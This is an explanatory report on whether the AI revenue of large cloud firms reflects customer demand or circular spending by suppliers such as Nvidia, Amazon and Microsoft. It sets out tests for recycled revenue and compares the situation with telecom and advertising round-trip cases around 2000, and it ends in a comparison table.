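# Customer demand or circular spending: what financial disclosures show about the AI revenue of large cloud firms

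## How a supplier's money can return as revenue

Large cloud firms rent out computing power by the hour or under multi-year contracts. The biggest, also called hyperscalers, are Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet, the parent of Google. Their cloud businesses are growing fast, mainly because of AI. In the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 per cent from a year earlier to $30.71 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Amazon (2026) reported growth of 39.3 per cent at its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the fastest in nearly five years. These figures are unaudited.

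Some of the cloud firms' revenue comes from AI labs, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies train the most advanced AI models and sell access to them, both of which require enormous amounts of computing. The labs have raised a good deal of their money from the firms that sell them this computing and from Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips used for it. A cloud firm can therefore book as revenue money that it, or its own chip supplier, first provided to the customer. Spending is circular when the buyer pays, directly or through intermediaries, with money from the seller or the seller's suppliers. A cloud firm's total revenue includes this spending without separating it from payments by customers, such as hospitals, that use their own income.

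### Who pays whom

Chip makers sell processors to cloud firms, which install them in data centres and rent them to AI labs. The labs then sell AI services to people and companies. The economics writer Noah Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, describes this chain as far as the labs. Payments move in the opposite direction, from each buyer to its supplier.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The other $47.5 billion came from industrial and enterprise buyers and from "AI clouds". The AI clouds include neoclouds, which are smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius that buy Nvidia's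 chips and rent them out.

In practice, a firm can be both a supplier and a customer of another firm. According to Capacity's *What is circular financing in AI infrastructure* (2026), Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds under commitments worth around $60 billion. Nvidia has agreed to rent back $6.3 billion of computing from CoreWeave. "We are increasingly going to be customers of each other," Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, according to Quartz.

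A lab can pay its computing bill with money from end customers, outside investors or suppliers. End-customer money comes from people and organisations that use AI and are not financed by an AI supplier. Outside investors sell the lab neither chips nor computing, so their capital is not recycled money, but it is not customer demand either. OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, which closed in March 2026, mixed supplier money with other capital. Morningstar's *Ahead of IPOs, AI giants keep making circular deals* puts Amazon's share at up to $50 billion and Nvidia's at $30 billion, which together make up to about two-thirds of the total. Once the money is in OpenAI's bank account, nobody can tell which dollar paid which bill, so an outsider can only work with proportions.

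### Three routes back to the supplier

The shortest route involves only a cloud firm and an AI lab. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at once and the rest when OpenAI met certain conditions. In the same announcement, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of capacity (data centres are measured by the power they draw) running on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Amazon pays OpenAI and receives preferred shares, OpenAI pays AWS for servers, and AWS records those payments as revenue as it delivers the service.

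Amazon's purchase of shares swaps one asset for another, so it does not count as an expense, but the money that comes back counts as revenue. The income statement, which sets revenue against costs, therefore shows the returning money but not the investment. Amazon still has to buy chips and electricity to provide the service, so this revenue is not all profit.

The money can also return through a third company. Nvidia buys shares in OpenAI. OpenAI has a $300 billion contract for data centres with Oracle, and Oracle spends billions on Nvidia chips to fill them. Nvidia invoices Oracle for the chips, and the invoice need not mention OpenAI. The same dollar can also count as revenue twice, at Oracle when OpenAI pays its rent and at Nvidia when Oracle pays for chips. Oracle must install the chips before it can rent them out, so it has to find the money for them before most of OpenAI's rent arrives,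 although people usually describe the rent as coming first.

The last route needs no investment. A supplier can lend to a customer, or promise a lender or landlord that it will pay if the customer does not. Nvidia has made such a promise for a planned campus in Ohio, guaranteeing leases from the developer SB Energy up to a cap of $105 billion. The site is to give OpenAI its first 4.25 gigawatts of computing there. The guarantee makes it easier for the developer to borrow money to build the campus, which will use Nvidia's hardware. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), Nvidia's guarantees could total $118 billion, and it had paid nothing under them by that date. Lenders and tenants are supplying the cash, so unless Nvidia has to pay, the guarantee helps it make sales without any of its own money returning as revenue.

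### Four things that people call circular

People call at least four different arrangements "circular". Smith complains that they use the word sloppily, and gives as an example OpenAI's deal with the chip maker AMD, in which OpenAI, the customer, acquires shares in AMD.

The worst case is a sham sale, or round trip. Smith imagines two start-ups that secretly agree to buy advertising space on each other's websites. The same money goes back and forth, and each company reports higher revenue, which makes it look better to investors but brings no other gain. This is fraud because the companies collude to present transactions with no commercial purpose as real trade. Smith adds that a milder version can arise legally, without collusion, when many start-ups depend on sales to one another.

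Vendor financing is a loan, investment, guarantee or other support that a seller provides to help a customer buy from it. For example, General Motors lends people money to buy its cars. The buyers get cars they want, and GM discloses the loans to its shareholders. Similarly, an AI lab that rents servers with a supplier's money gets working servers, which it uses to train models and answer paying users' requests.

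A supplier's strategic investment in an AI lab looks the same from outside whether or not the lab would have bought from it anyway, because in both cases the supplier provides money and receives orders. Accounts don't record whether the lab could have raised the money from someone else and placed the same order. That probably varies by lab and by year, since a lab with many willing investors needs a supplier's money less than one that has just missed its targets.

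A company can depend heavily on one customer without financing it. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* gives an estimate of about 70 per cent for OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI sales. Losing OpenAI as a customer would hurt Microsoft just as much if it had never owned a share in the company. Nvidia looks less exposed to the labs on this measure. EconoTimes reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, puts the major labs at about 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2026. If that figure covers only direct purchases, Nvidia's exposure is higher, because labs also rent its chips through cloud firms.

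Only the sham sale is fraud. In the other cases, the seller delivers a real service that the customer uses, and it may record the revenue if it follows the accounting rules and makes the required disclosures. But that revenue may not last, because a customer that buys with its supplier's money may have to stop when the supplier stops providing it. A supplier that invests in its customers can lose money on those investments as well as sales. James Kisner of Water Tower Research told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, that Nvidia is "double exposed" because a fall in AI spending would cut both its chip sales and the value of its stakes. A large customer can also run short of money. Morningstar relayed a report that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had warned that the company might fail to pay for future computing contracts if its revenue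 did not grow faster, but notes that OpenAI disputes the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting.

### The filings

Most of the better evidence comes from documents that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The fullest is the annual report, or Form 10-K. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), for the year to 30 June, contains a description of the business, a list of risks, management's discussion of the results, and the financial statements with their notes. Outside accountants audit the financial statements and notes, and at large companies they also give an opinion on the controls used to prepare them. They do not audit the rest, so a growth rate in management's discussion has weaker backing than a figure in a note.

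A quarterly report, or Form 10-Q, covers each of the first three quarters of a company's financial year. Its statements are unaudited, and Microsoft labels its income statement that way in its report for December 2025. Accountants normally review the figures, which involves much less checking than an audit. Companies also file a Form 8-K when something important happens between reports. Amazon (2026) used one to disclose its agreement to buy the second batch of OpenAI shares, worth $35 billion.

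The labs have been private companies, so outsiders could learn about them mainly from their suppliers' accounts. That changes when a lab files a Form S-1, the registration document and prospectus for a sale of shares to the public. The form contains audited annual statements, usually with unaudited figures for the most recent months, and a long, unaudited description of the business. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports from Anthropic's filing that one supplier, Google, holds an option to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, and that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with another, AWS, by April 2036.

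A passage in a supplier's filing may mention both its investment in a customer and its sales to that customer without giving the value of the sales. *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (Calcbench, 2026) quotes Amazon's report for the first quarter of 2026, in which the passage on Amazon's stake in Anthropic mentions "a commercial arrangement primarily for the provision of AWS cloud services". That sentence gives no amount. Audited figures also arrive late. Amazon made its whole investment in OpenAI during 2026 and its financial year ends in December, so no audited annual accounts cover any of that investment yet.

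### The main links

News reports tend to add together money already paid, money owed under a contract and money only discussed. Amazon's investment in OpenAI went through all three stages within six months. Amazon announced $50 billion in February and signed a binding letter for $35 billion of it. By the end of July it had paid the full amount in instalments of $15 billion, $13.7 billion and $21.3 billion, as TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* reported from the company's filing.

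Other deals shrink or stall before completion. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Its share of a later funding round was $30 billion, but Capacity was still repeating the $100 billion figure four months after that round, in July 2026. In August DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) cited reports of talks about almost $250 billion of Nvidia guarantees for an OpenAI data centre project. Nvidia later disclosed a cap of less than half that amount for the Ohio campus.

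In the table, "completed" means the money has been paid, and "committed" means there is an agreement to pay or buy. "Announced" means a company or the press has described a deal, but it is unclear how much of it is binding. The Microsoft row relies on CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*, a Polish account of Microsoft's annual report. Amazon's total for Anthropic comes from Amazon's unaudited quarterly filings and includes $10 billion of non-voting shares bought in the second quarter of 2026, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*.

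| Link | Supplier's money or support | Lab's purchases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $11.9bn completed; a further $1.1bn committed | $250bn of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service: committed | CentrumXP |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50bn: completed | $138bn of AWS services: committed | TMTPost; Morningstar |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $18bn: completed | At least $110bn of AWS services: committed | EconoTimes |
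| Google and Anthropic | $40bn: announced | Several gigawatts of Google's AI chips: announced | Morningstar |
| Nvidia and OpenAI | $30bn of shares: committed; lease guarantee of up to $105bn: committed, nothing paid | Next-generation Nvidia chips: committed | Morningstar; EconoTimes |
| Oracle and OpenAI | Indirect: Nvidia's money, by way of OpenAI | $300bn of data-centre capacity: committed | Smith |

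The promised purchases are much larger than the investments. Amazon's $18 billion investment in Anthropic would cover at most a sixth of what Anthropic has promised to spend on AWS, and its $50 billion investment in OpenAI would cover a little over a third of OpenAI's AWS contract. CentrumXP reports that Microsoft received $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about twice the total Microsoft has ever invested in it. Most of that year's revenue therefore cannot have been Microsoft's own money coming back, though some of it may have been Nvidia's. A supplier's money can also cover a larger share of the first bills than of the whole contract, because the investments arrive early and the purchases are spread over many years.

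### The worry and the defence

Critics think these deals make demand look larger than it is. Paul Krugman, whom Smith quotes, borrows Azeem Azhar's phrase "financial ouroboros", after the snake that eats its own tail, to describe revenue that is really the same money going round. Todd Castagno of Morgan Stanley has warned, in Quartz's paraphrase, that the loops can inflate demand and valuations without creating economic value. Grogan (2026) goes furthest. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan argues that an ordinary investor presses a young company to spend less on servers, but an investor that owns the servers has no reason to. On this account, the lab's costs rise, and the rising costs then justify a higher valuation at the next round. The conflict of interest is clear, but Grogan's main evidence that it drove the boom is a run of rising valuations at Anthropic, which rising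 sales could also have produced. In its 2026 annual report, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, named circular financing among the three biggest risks to world financial stability, according to Capacity.

Smith defends the deals in a piece that Asia Times republished in full, arguing that they look more like car loans than round trips. Revenue moves only one way, since OpenAI buys chips from Nvidia and Nvidia buys nothing comparable back, and OpenAI needs the chips for its business. Nvidia is a closely watched public company whose share price did not jump when it announced the OpenAI investment, so investors do not seem to have been fooled. Nvidia is also a sensible lender because it can raise money more cheaply than a private lab can. Smith even sees some safety in the arrangement, because a stronger OpenAI would make Nvidia less dependent on a handful of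 huge cloud firms. Other defenders point to scarcity, saying that buyers must commit years ahead to get the best chips and that financing helps them do so. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a strategist at the bank ING, told DW that "genuine demand" appears to support the investment. These are good reasons to doubt that the deals are shams, but they do not show how much the labs would buy without the help. Smith also grants that the deals amount to a leveraged bet on AI, which would make a general crash worse. That bet has grown since Smith wrote in October 2025. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, Osmonbekov reports, against $4.95 billion in the same months a year earlier.

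## Tests that separate customer money from recycled money

Critics and defenders of these deals disagree about how much of the cloud firms' revenue is supplier money and whether the labs would have bought the computing anyway. The research firm IDC (2026) calls it "nearly impossible from the outside" to separate out the circular flows, because no company involved has a reason to publish the breakdown. Outsiders can still calculate the most money a seller could have recycled, how much its growth depends on one customer, how much end-customer money enters the whole chain, and how much of a lab's computing bill its users could pay.

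The arithmetic is easier to follow with an invented lab. In one year it receives 50 and spends 50:

| Money in | | Money out | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 15 | Cloud computing | 30 |
| Outside investors | 20 | Wages and everything else | 20 |
| Its cloud firm | 10 | | |
| A chip maker | 5 | | |
| Total | 50 | Total | 50 |

So the lab has 15 of end-customer money, 20 of outside capital and 15 of supplier money. How much of the 30 it pays the cloud firm is supplier money?

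The answer could be anything from 0 to 15, because cash is interchangeable. The lab could have paid the whole cloud bill with the 35 it had from users and outside investors and spent the suppliers' 15 on wages, or it could have spent all 15 on computing. A pro rata split assumes that the lab pays every bill from the same mix of money. Suppliers provided 30 per cent of its cash, so this method attributes 30 per cent of the cloud bill, or 9, to them. The convention is reasonable, but any other figure from 0 to 15 is equally consistent with the lab's finances.

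The range would be narrower if outside investors had put in only 10. The lab would then have had 25 from sources other than its suppliers to pay a bill of 30, so at least 5 must have come from suppliers. Accounts can therefore give upper and lower limits on recycling, which are sometimes close together, but not an exact share.

### The ceiling on direct recycling

The simplest test compares what a seller has put into a customer with what the customer has bought from it:

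*ceiling = seller's cash funding of the customer ÷ customer's purchases from the seller*

In the example this is 10 ÷ 30, so at most a third of the cloud firm's revenue from the lab can be its own money coming back. Adding the chip maker's 5 raises the ceiling to a half. The previous section's comparison of Amazon's investment in Anthropic with Anthropic's promised spending on AWS was the same kind of calculation, although it used future purchases.

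The test uses the ratio between the cash the seller has paid the customer and the purchases the customer has made. The cash paid is usually easier to find. Neither figure should be based on announced totals. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, cites a widely used figure of more than $800 billion for circular arrangements but notes that it combines signed contracts with letters of intent.

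A low ceiling can be falsely reassuring because it covers only cash. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US competition regulator, drew on internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to September 2024. It found that the cloud firms were investing to a significant extent by providing computing, and that some of the discounts they gave their partner labs were much larger than certain publicly advertised ones. A discount is not recorded anywhere as funding, and it reduces the lab's recorded purchases.

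Guarantees are a bigger gap in the ceiling. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*, cites a tally by The Information, a technology news site, of Nvidia's support for neoclouds as of its July quarter. Nvidia had invested or agreed to invest a little over $7 billion directly, and had disclosed up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments. The ceiling would include at most the $7 billion and leave out the rest.

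### One customer's share of growth

Investors in cloud firms care about growth more than about the level of revenue, so many of the quoted figures concern one customer's share of it. Two formulas are in use:

*share of growth = rise in the customer's purchases ÷ rise in the seller's revenue*

*growth without the customer = (this year's revenue − this year's purchases) ÷ (last year's revenue − last year's purchases) − 1*

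Both tests need figures for two years. Suppose the cloud firm's total revenue rose from 100 to 130, while the lab's purchases rose from 18 to 30. The lab accounts for 12 of the extra 30, or 40 per cent of the growth. Without the lab, revenue grew from 82 to 100, which is 22 per cent instead of 30.

This calculation goes badly wrong if the customer is removed from only the latest year. Revenue without the lab then appears flat at 100, and the lab appears to account for all of the growth. MZ (2026), a former Azure salesperson who still owns Microsoft shares, says this mistake is behind a popular claim that OpenAI supplied 69 per cent of the growth in Microsoft's main cloud segment, which would have grown only 8 per cent without it. MZ reproduced both numbers by treating OpenAI's whole bill for 2025 as new, although OpenAI had already spent billions with Microsoft in 2024. After removing OpenAI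 from both years, MZ estimates that the rest of the segment grew by 15 to 25 per cent.

The range is wide because Microsoft had not published OpenAI's spending for the earlier year. The denominator also matters, because a lab will account for a larger share of growth in AI services than of growth in all cloud services. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) notes that the largest cloud firms publish no formal split between the two.

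Even done properly, this test measures how much a cloud firm depends on a customer, regardless of who finances that customer. "Growth without the customer" also isn't a forecast of what would happen if the customer left, because a cloud firm that is short of servers could rent the freed ones to someone else. In a document that the FTC staff read, one cloud firm reasoned that it could resell the lab's capacity or use it internally if the lab ran out of money.

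### Counting suppliers and labs as one company

When a parent company controls a subsidiary, it publishes consolidated accounts that leave out sales between the two. An analyst can do the same on paper for suppliers and labs:

*end-customer revenue of the group = sum of the members' revenues − sales among the members*

For the invented lab, the group consists of the chip maker, the cloud firm and the lab. The cloud firm's 30 of revenue from the lab cancels, as does whatever the chip maker earned by selling the cloud firm the chips for this work. The suppliers' investments cancel too, because they only move money around inside the group. The outside investors' 20 is real money from outside, but it is funding and was never revenue. What remains is the 15 that users paid. (The cloud firm's sales to its other customers would also remain, but they have nothing to do with the lab.)

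Real accounts do not remove sales to companies in which the seller holds a minority stake, because such a stake does not give control. The Next Web's *Nvidia now holds $99bn in shares* contrasts Nvidia's shareholdings with its $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nvidia will consolidate Hugging Face but not the companies in which it only holds shares, so its sales to those companies stay in its revenue.

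Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, applied a version of this test to the whole industry, using run rates from late 2025 and early 2026. The revenues of six layers of sellers, from chip makers to app developers, totaled $521 billion. Dubach first subtracted the chip layer's $310 billion, because the firms that buy chips recover the cost in their own prices. Dubach then subtracted $66 billion of chips that server makers had passed on, $4 billion that Microsoft had paid CoreWeave, and $18 billion of overlap from cloud firms reselling OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. That left about $123 billion, less than a quarter of the original total.

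Around $50 billion of that $123 billion remainder is based on press releases, executives' remarks and outside estimates. Dubach also does not deduct the labs' own computing bills, so money can still count twice when a user pays OpenAI and OpenAI uses the payment to rent servers from Azure. This makes the figure too high as a measure of end-customer money, but it also leaves out AI revenue that Google and Oracle do not disclose. Dubach puts the total at roughly $160 billion after adding plausible estimates for these and other gaps.

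Consolidation cancels a sale no matter who financed it. In the example, the cloud firm reports 30, and 15 remains after consolidation. The other 15 is not necessarily recycled, because the lab could have paid that part of the bill entirely from outside investors' money. The test shows how much end customers put into the chain, and the rest may be supplier money, outside capital or both.

The result also depends on who counts as an end customer. *AI's Circular Psychosis*, from the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, which is hostile to the industry, argues that AI start-ups mostly spend their investors' money on models. If so, part of the 15 from "users" is venture capital that has passed through a start-up. If Nvidia is a shareholder in one of those start-ups, some of that capital is supplier money. Customers' funding can always be traced back further, so the analyst has to choose a point at which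 to treat a payment as final.

### How much of the bill users could pay

Coverage compares a lab's sales with its computing costs:

*coverage = lab's end-customer revenue ÷ lab's computing bill*

Here the ratio is 15 ÷ 30, or 50 per cent. Unless the lab had savings, at least half of its computing bill must have come from investors, though we again don't know which kind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes lab spending as largely financed by external investment rather than revenue, but "external investment" includes both a pension fund's money and Nvidia's.

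A supplier's investment can also attract outside capital, which makes the two harder to separate. The economist Baker (2026) argues in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* that Amazon's and Alphabet's investments in Anthropic were a vote of confidence that made other investors more willing to put money in. Baker does not estimate how much outside capital came in for this reason.

Both numbers in the fraction should come from the lab's own accounts, but labs define revenue differently. Suppose users pay 20 for a lab's models, partly through a cloud firm's online store, and the cloud firm keeps 5 as its cut. One lab would report revenue of 20 and a selling cost of 5, while another would report revenue of 15. With the same users and the same bill, coverage would be 67 per cent for the first lab and 50 per cent for the second. This difference has already confused investors. *Adding It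 Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, when a figure of about $70 billion had been circulating. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners and OpenAI does not, so investors had increased OpenAI's number to make the two comparable.

The computing bill combines the cost of answering paying users with the cost of training new models. A lab with 50 per cent coverage might therefore earn a good margin on every user while spending heavily on its next model, or it might lose money on each request. Even full coverage would not make the invented lab self-supporting, because it has another 20 of costs.

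### When the money arrives

A supplier may invest in one year and receive the money back in another. Suppose the cloud firm's 10 arrived on the last day of December and the lab spent it on computing the following year, when no new supplier money came in. The ceiling would be a third in the first year, even though none of the 10 had returned to the cloud firm, and zero in the second, even though all of it had.

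Adding up all the funding and all the purchases since the first investment mostly solves this, because a lab cannot spend money before it receives it, but it can buy on credit. At the end of June 2026, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, about three months' worth of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI for the year, by MZ's calculation. So a cloud firm can record revenue in June and invest in the lab in July, and the lab can use that investment to pay the June invoice. It is safer to count only purchases the lab has already paid for. Even then, a cumulative ratio can hide heavy recycling in the early years.

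Borrowing for data centres also delays the bill. Epoch AI, a research group, identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing for a build-out that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. If a developer borrows the money and the lab starts paying rent when the site opens, the lab's computing bill is low during construction, so its coverage looks better than it will later.

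### Whether the purchase depended on the investment

Even if an analyst could establish that exactly 9 of the cloud firm's 30 was supplier money, that would not show whether the firm's revenue would have been lower without its investment.

If the cloud firm had refused to invest, outside investors might have put in 30 instead of 20. The lab would then have bought the same 30 of computing, and the investment would have added nothing to the cloud firm's revenue. Or the refusal might have frightened the outside investors, as Baker's argument implies, so that they put in only 12. The lab would then have had 32 in all and, after spending 20 on wages and other costs, could have bought only 12 of computing. The cloud firm's revenue would have been 18 lower, which is more than the 10 it invested. The ceiling limits only how much of the cloud firm's cash can come back, not how much of its revenue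 depends on the investment.

Fortune (2025) wrote that a relatively small share of Nvidia's revenue appeared to be "driven by" its financing of customers. That claim depends on how much those customers would have bought without the financing, which could not be established by comparing Nvidia's investments with its sales. The evidence has to come from how Nvidia and its customers behaved.

Timing is the weakest evidence that an investment caused a lab to buy more. Many labs have signed a large order in the same announcement as an investment, but suppliers like to invest in customers whose orders are about to grow, so the two would often coincide even if the investment did not affect the order. It would help more to know whether the lab's purchases were already rising at the same rate before the investment, or whether a similar lab without one ordered less.

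Contract terms are better evidence. The FTC staff found that the partnerships required labs to spend a large portion of the cloud firm's investment on that firm's services. Internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw a link between the investment and the lab's spending commitment, although at least one cloud firm had said publicly that the two were separate and that separate teams had decided on them. One cloud firm listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. AMD ties its support to purchases even more closely. According to Castellano, who writes a semiconductor newsletter, OpenAI and Meta earn the right to buy AMD shares under their warrants only as they reach set levels of chip purchases.

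Still, a condition adds demand only if it requires the customer to buy more than it would have bought anyway. If the invented lab needs 30 of computing regardless, a contract requiring it to spend 10 with its cloud firm creates no demand. But the contract may determine which cloud firm gets the order, and that matters nearly as much to the firm's shareholders.

When a supplier pulls back, its rivals' sales give some idea of what would happen without it. In early 2025 Microsoft walked away from two data centre leases, and investors thought Amazon was buying few AI chips for its size. According to dcahn's *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics*, Oracle and CoreWeave took up the demand they left. So the demand did not depend on Microsoft or Amazon, but it may have depended on Nvidia, which owns part of CoreWeave and has promised to buy its unused capacity. Competing offers from investors would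 also be informative. If several funds with nothing to sell had offered an AI lab the same money as its supplier did, on similar terms, the supplier's investment probably made little difference to what the lab could buy.

A lab's purchases from firms that have not invested in it are also useful evidence, because the seller's money cannot be funding them. Matsuoka reports that Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 200,000 AI chips, from xAI and SpaceX for about $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic evidently wants far more computing than its deals with Amazon and Google require it to buy. But it may be paying part of the rent with money those two companies invested, so the lease is stronger evidence that Anthropic wants the computing than that it could pay for it without them.

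Suppliers' own reasons for investing sometimes suggest that the investments bring in orders. In August 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, defended the company's support for customers by listing what it gained, including "the business they create for us", Gizmodo reported. Kress rejected the label of circular financing, but an investment creates business only if some orders would not have come without it. She made the remark in a pitch to shareholders and did not estimate how many such orders there were.

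## Past cases of supplier-financed and round-trip revenue

Around 2000, telecom and internet companies also lent to their customers, bought from them and paid for each other's advertising. Several then collapsed or had to correct their accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) obtained contracts and internal emails from some of them, which makes it possible to compare what shareholders could read at the time with what came out later.

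### Lucent and Nortel: loans to telephone companies

Lucent, formerly part of AT&T, made equipment for telephone and data networks. Some of its customers were start-up carriers that could not pay for a network from their own income, so Lucent lent them money or guaranteed their debts. Tech Monitor called Lucent the most aggressive of a group of suppliers, including Nortel and Motorola, that won start-up customers this way.

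Lucent Technologies disclosed its lending to customers in its *Form 10-Q* (2000), the unaudited report for the quarter to June. It had promised customers about $7.7 billion in loans, of which it had advanced $1.5 billion, and had agreed to guarantee about $1.0 billion of their debts. The company said network operators were demanding finance as a condition of placing orders. It also said that customers were paying more slowly, and that its operations had used $378 million of cash in nine months, although it reported $1.7 billion of income from them.

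Redfield (2001), an accountant, copied the loan totals from two annual reports into *Lucent Technologies Research Report* and commented, "First glance, things look okay here." The shares had already lost 84 per cent of their value in about a year, but Redfield rated them a strong buy for investors who could tolerate risk.

Then the start-ups ran out of money. Winstar, a carrier that owed Lucent a large sum, defaulted even though Lucent had extended its deadline several times. Lucent Technologies' *Annual Report 2002* (2002) records charges of $4.0 billion for bad debts and customer loans over three financial years. By September 2001 Lucent had set aside $2.1 billion against the $3.0 billion that customers had borrowed, so it expected to lose about 70 per cent of that money. Its revenue fell by 26 per cent in one year and 42 per cent in the next. Lucent lost $26 billion on its continuing business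 in those two years. Bad debts made up only $3.5 billion of that, and far more came from the collapse in orders and the cost of shrinking the company to match.

The SEC (2004) alleged that Lucent improperly recorded $1.148 billion of revenue in its 2000 financial year, about 3 per cent of the total. In at least ten deals, staff had offered customers credits and other incentives without reporting them. Some hid these side agreements from Lucent's own finance department, so readers of the accounts could not have found them. One of the deals was a $125 million software sale to Winstar. Lucent had taken the same amount off its revenue in November 2000, blaming "a revenue recognition issue", according to Computerworld's *Lucent restates revenue downward by $125 million* (2000). Lucent settled with the SEC without admitting the allegations and paid $25 million for failing to cooperate.

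Nortel is a weaker example. Investment Executive's *Lucent fined $25 million by SEC in fraud case* (2004) reports that the SEC was investigating Nortel's accounts, and that the company had fired several top executives and halved its reported 2003 profit. But Nortel earned that profit after the telecom crash, so the scandal provides little evidence about its loans to customers during the boom.

### Qwest and Global Crossing: swaps of network capacity

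Qwest and Global Crossing built fibre-optic networks and sold other carriers the right to use part of the capacity, often for 20 years or more. As demand weakened, many carriers would buy only if the seller bought a similar amount from them. In September 2001, for example, Qwest sold Global Crossing $63.4 million of capacity in North America and bought $67.2 million of capacity in South America. The SEC alleged that the two companies faxed each other copies of cheques before the quarter ended and moved the money on 1 October.

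A swap can make sense if each side needs what it gets. At the opening of a hearing on the two companies, the chairman of the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations said that buying capacity from another carrier could make the market more efficient.

In May 2001 Global Crossing told shareholders that it had received $375 million from carriers to which it had made "substantial capital commitments" totalling $625 million, but it did not say that the sales depended on the purchases. The SEC's *In the Matter of Global Crossing Ltd* (2005) found that swaps made up 66 per cent of its capacity sales in the first quarter of 2001 and 91 per cent in the second. Global Crossing also left one customer out of its second-quarter disclosure, which reduced its reported swap receipts from $515 million to $345 million.

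Under standard accounting, the swaps added almost nothing to profit, because Global Crossing had to spread the revenue over the life of each contract. However, the company encouraged investors to look at "Cash Revenue", its own measure, which counted the money immediately. Swaps provided 32 per cent of Cash Revenue in the second quarter, and without them the company's preferred measure of earnings would have been a loss of $43 million instead of a gain of $472 million.

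The swaps also improved the cash flow statement. Global Crossing counted the money it received as cash from operations and the money it paid as investment. It reported $677 million of operating cash for the first half of 2001, including $890 million from swaps. Without them the figure would have been minus $213 million. (The SEC's order prints this as a positive number, apparently by mistake.)

A whistle-blower questioned Global Crossing's accounting in a letter to its top lawyer five months before the company filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, according to an SEC (2002) staff memo. The SEC later ordered the company to stop breaking the reporting rules. Three executives agreed to pay $100,000 each, but neither they nor the company admitted the SEC's findings.

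Qwest recorded much of the revenue from its capacity sales immediately but did not at first tell shareholders the amounts. In the last three days of June 2001, it signed capacity sales worth more than $495 million. It recorded $397 million of that revenue immediately, which made up 96 per cent of its capacity revenue for the quarter and brought its total revenue exactly to Wall Street's forecast. Qwest reported growth of 12.2 per cent, but growth would have been 6 per cent without one-off sales of capacity and equipment. Its accounting staff had twice drafted a disclosure of the capacity sales, and senior managers had rejected it both times. Qwest first published the amounts in August 2001, after analysts began to question its accounts.

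An internal study later found that Qwest could use or resell only a third of the international capacity it had acquired in swaps. The SEC alleged that Qwest had fraudulently recorded a total of $3.8 billion of revenue from swaps, ordinary capacity sales and equipment sales. Qwest agreed to pay a $250 million penalty without admitting the allegations (SEC, 2004).

### AOL and Homestore: advertising round trips

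AOL, an internet company that merged with Time Warner, faced a slowdown in online advertising from mid-2000. The SEC alleged that AOL gave other companies the means to buy advertising they would not otherwise have bought, and recorded the money as revenue when it came back. A separate order concerned the accounting for $400 million from Bertelsmann, a German media group.

The best-known chain involved Homestore, a property-listings website. Homestore paid outside firms for things it did not need, those firms bought advertising from AOL, and AOL bought advertising from Homestore. Homestore's own money came back to it as revenue. Homestore later corrected its accounts, and several of its executives pleaded guilty to criminal charges. The SEC (2005) charged Time Warner with overstating its own advertising revenue and helping three other companies commit fraud.

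AOL's shareholders could see the advertising revenue but not where the money had come from. In October 2002, months after the SEC began investigating, the company removed $190 million of revenue, which the SEC said reversed only some of the round trips. In the 2005 settlement, it agreed to reduce its advertising revenue by about $500 million and pay a $300 million fine, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *SEC Fines Time Warner*. It paid another $210 million to resolve criminal charges, according to AP's *Fraud charges, penalty settled*. Like Lucent, Time Warner settled without admitting the SEC's allegations.

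### How far the comparison with AI holds

| | Lucent's loans | Capacity swaps | AOL's round trips | AI labs today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the buyer use the purchase? | Yes, to build networks | Often not | It would not otherwise have bought it | Yes, to train models and serve users |
| Form of support | Loans and guarantees | A matching purchase | Cash, sometimes through third parties | Mainly shares and guarantees |
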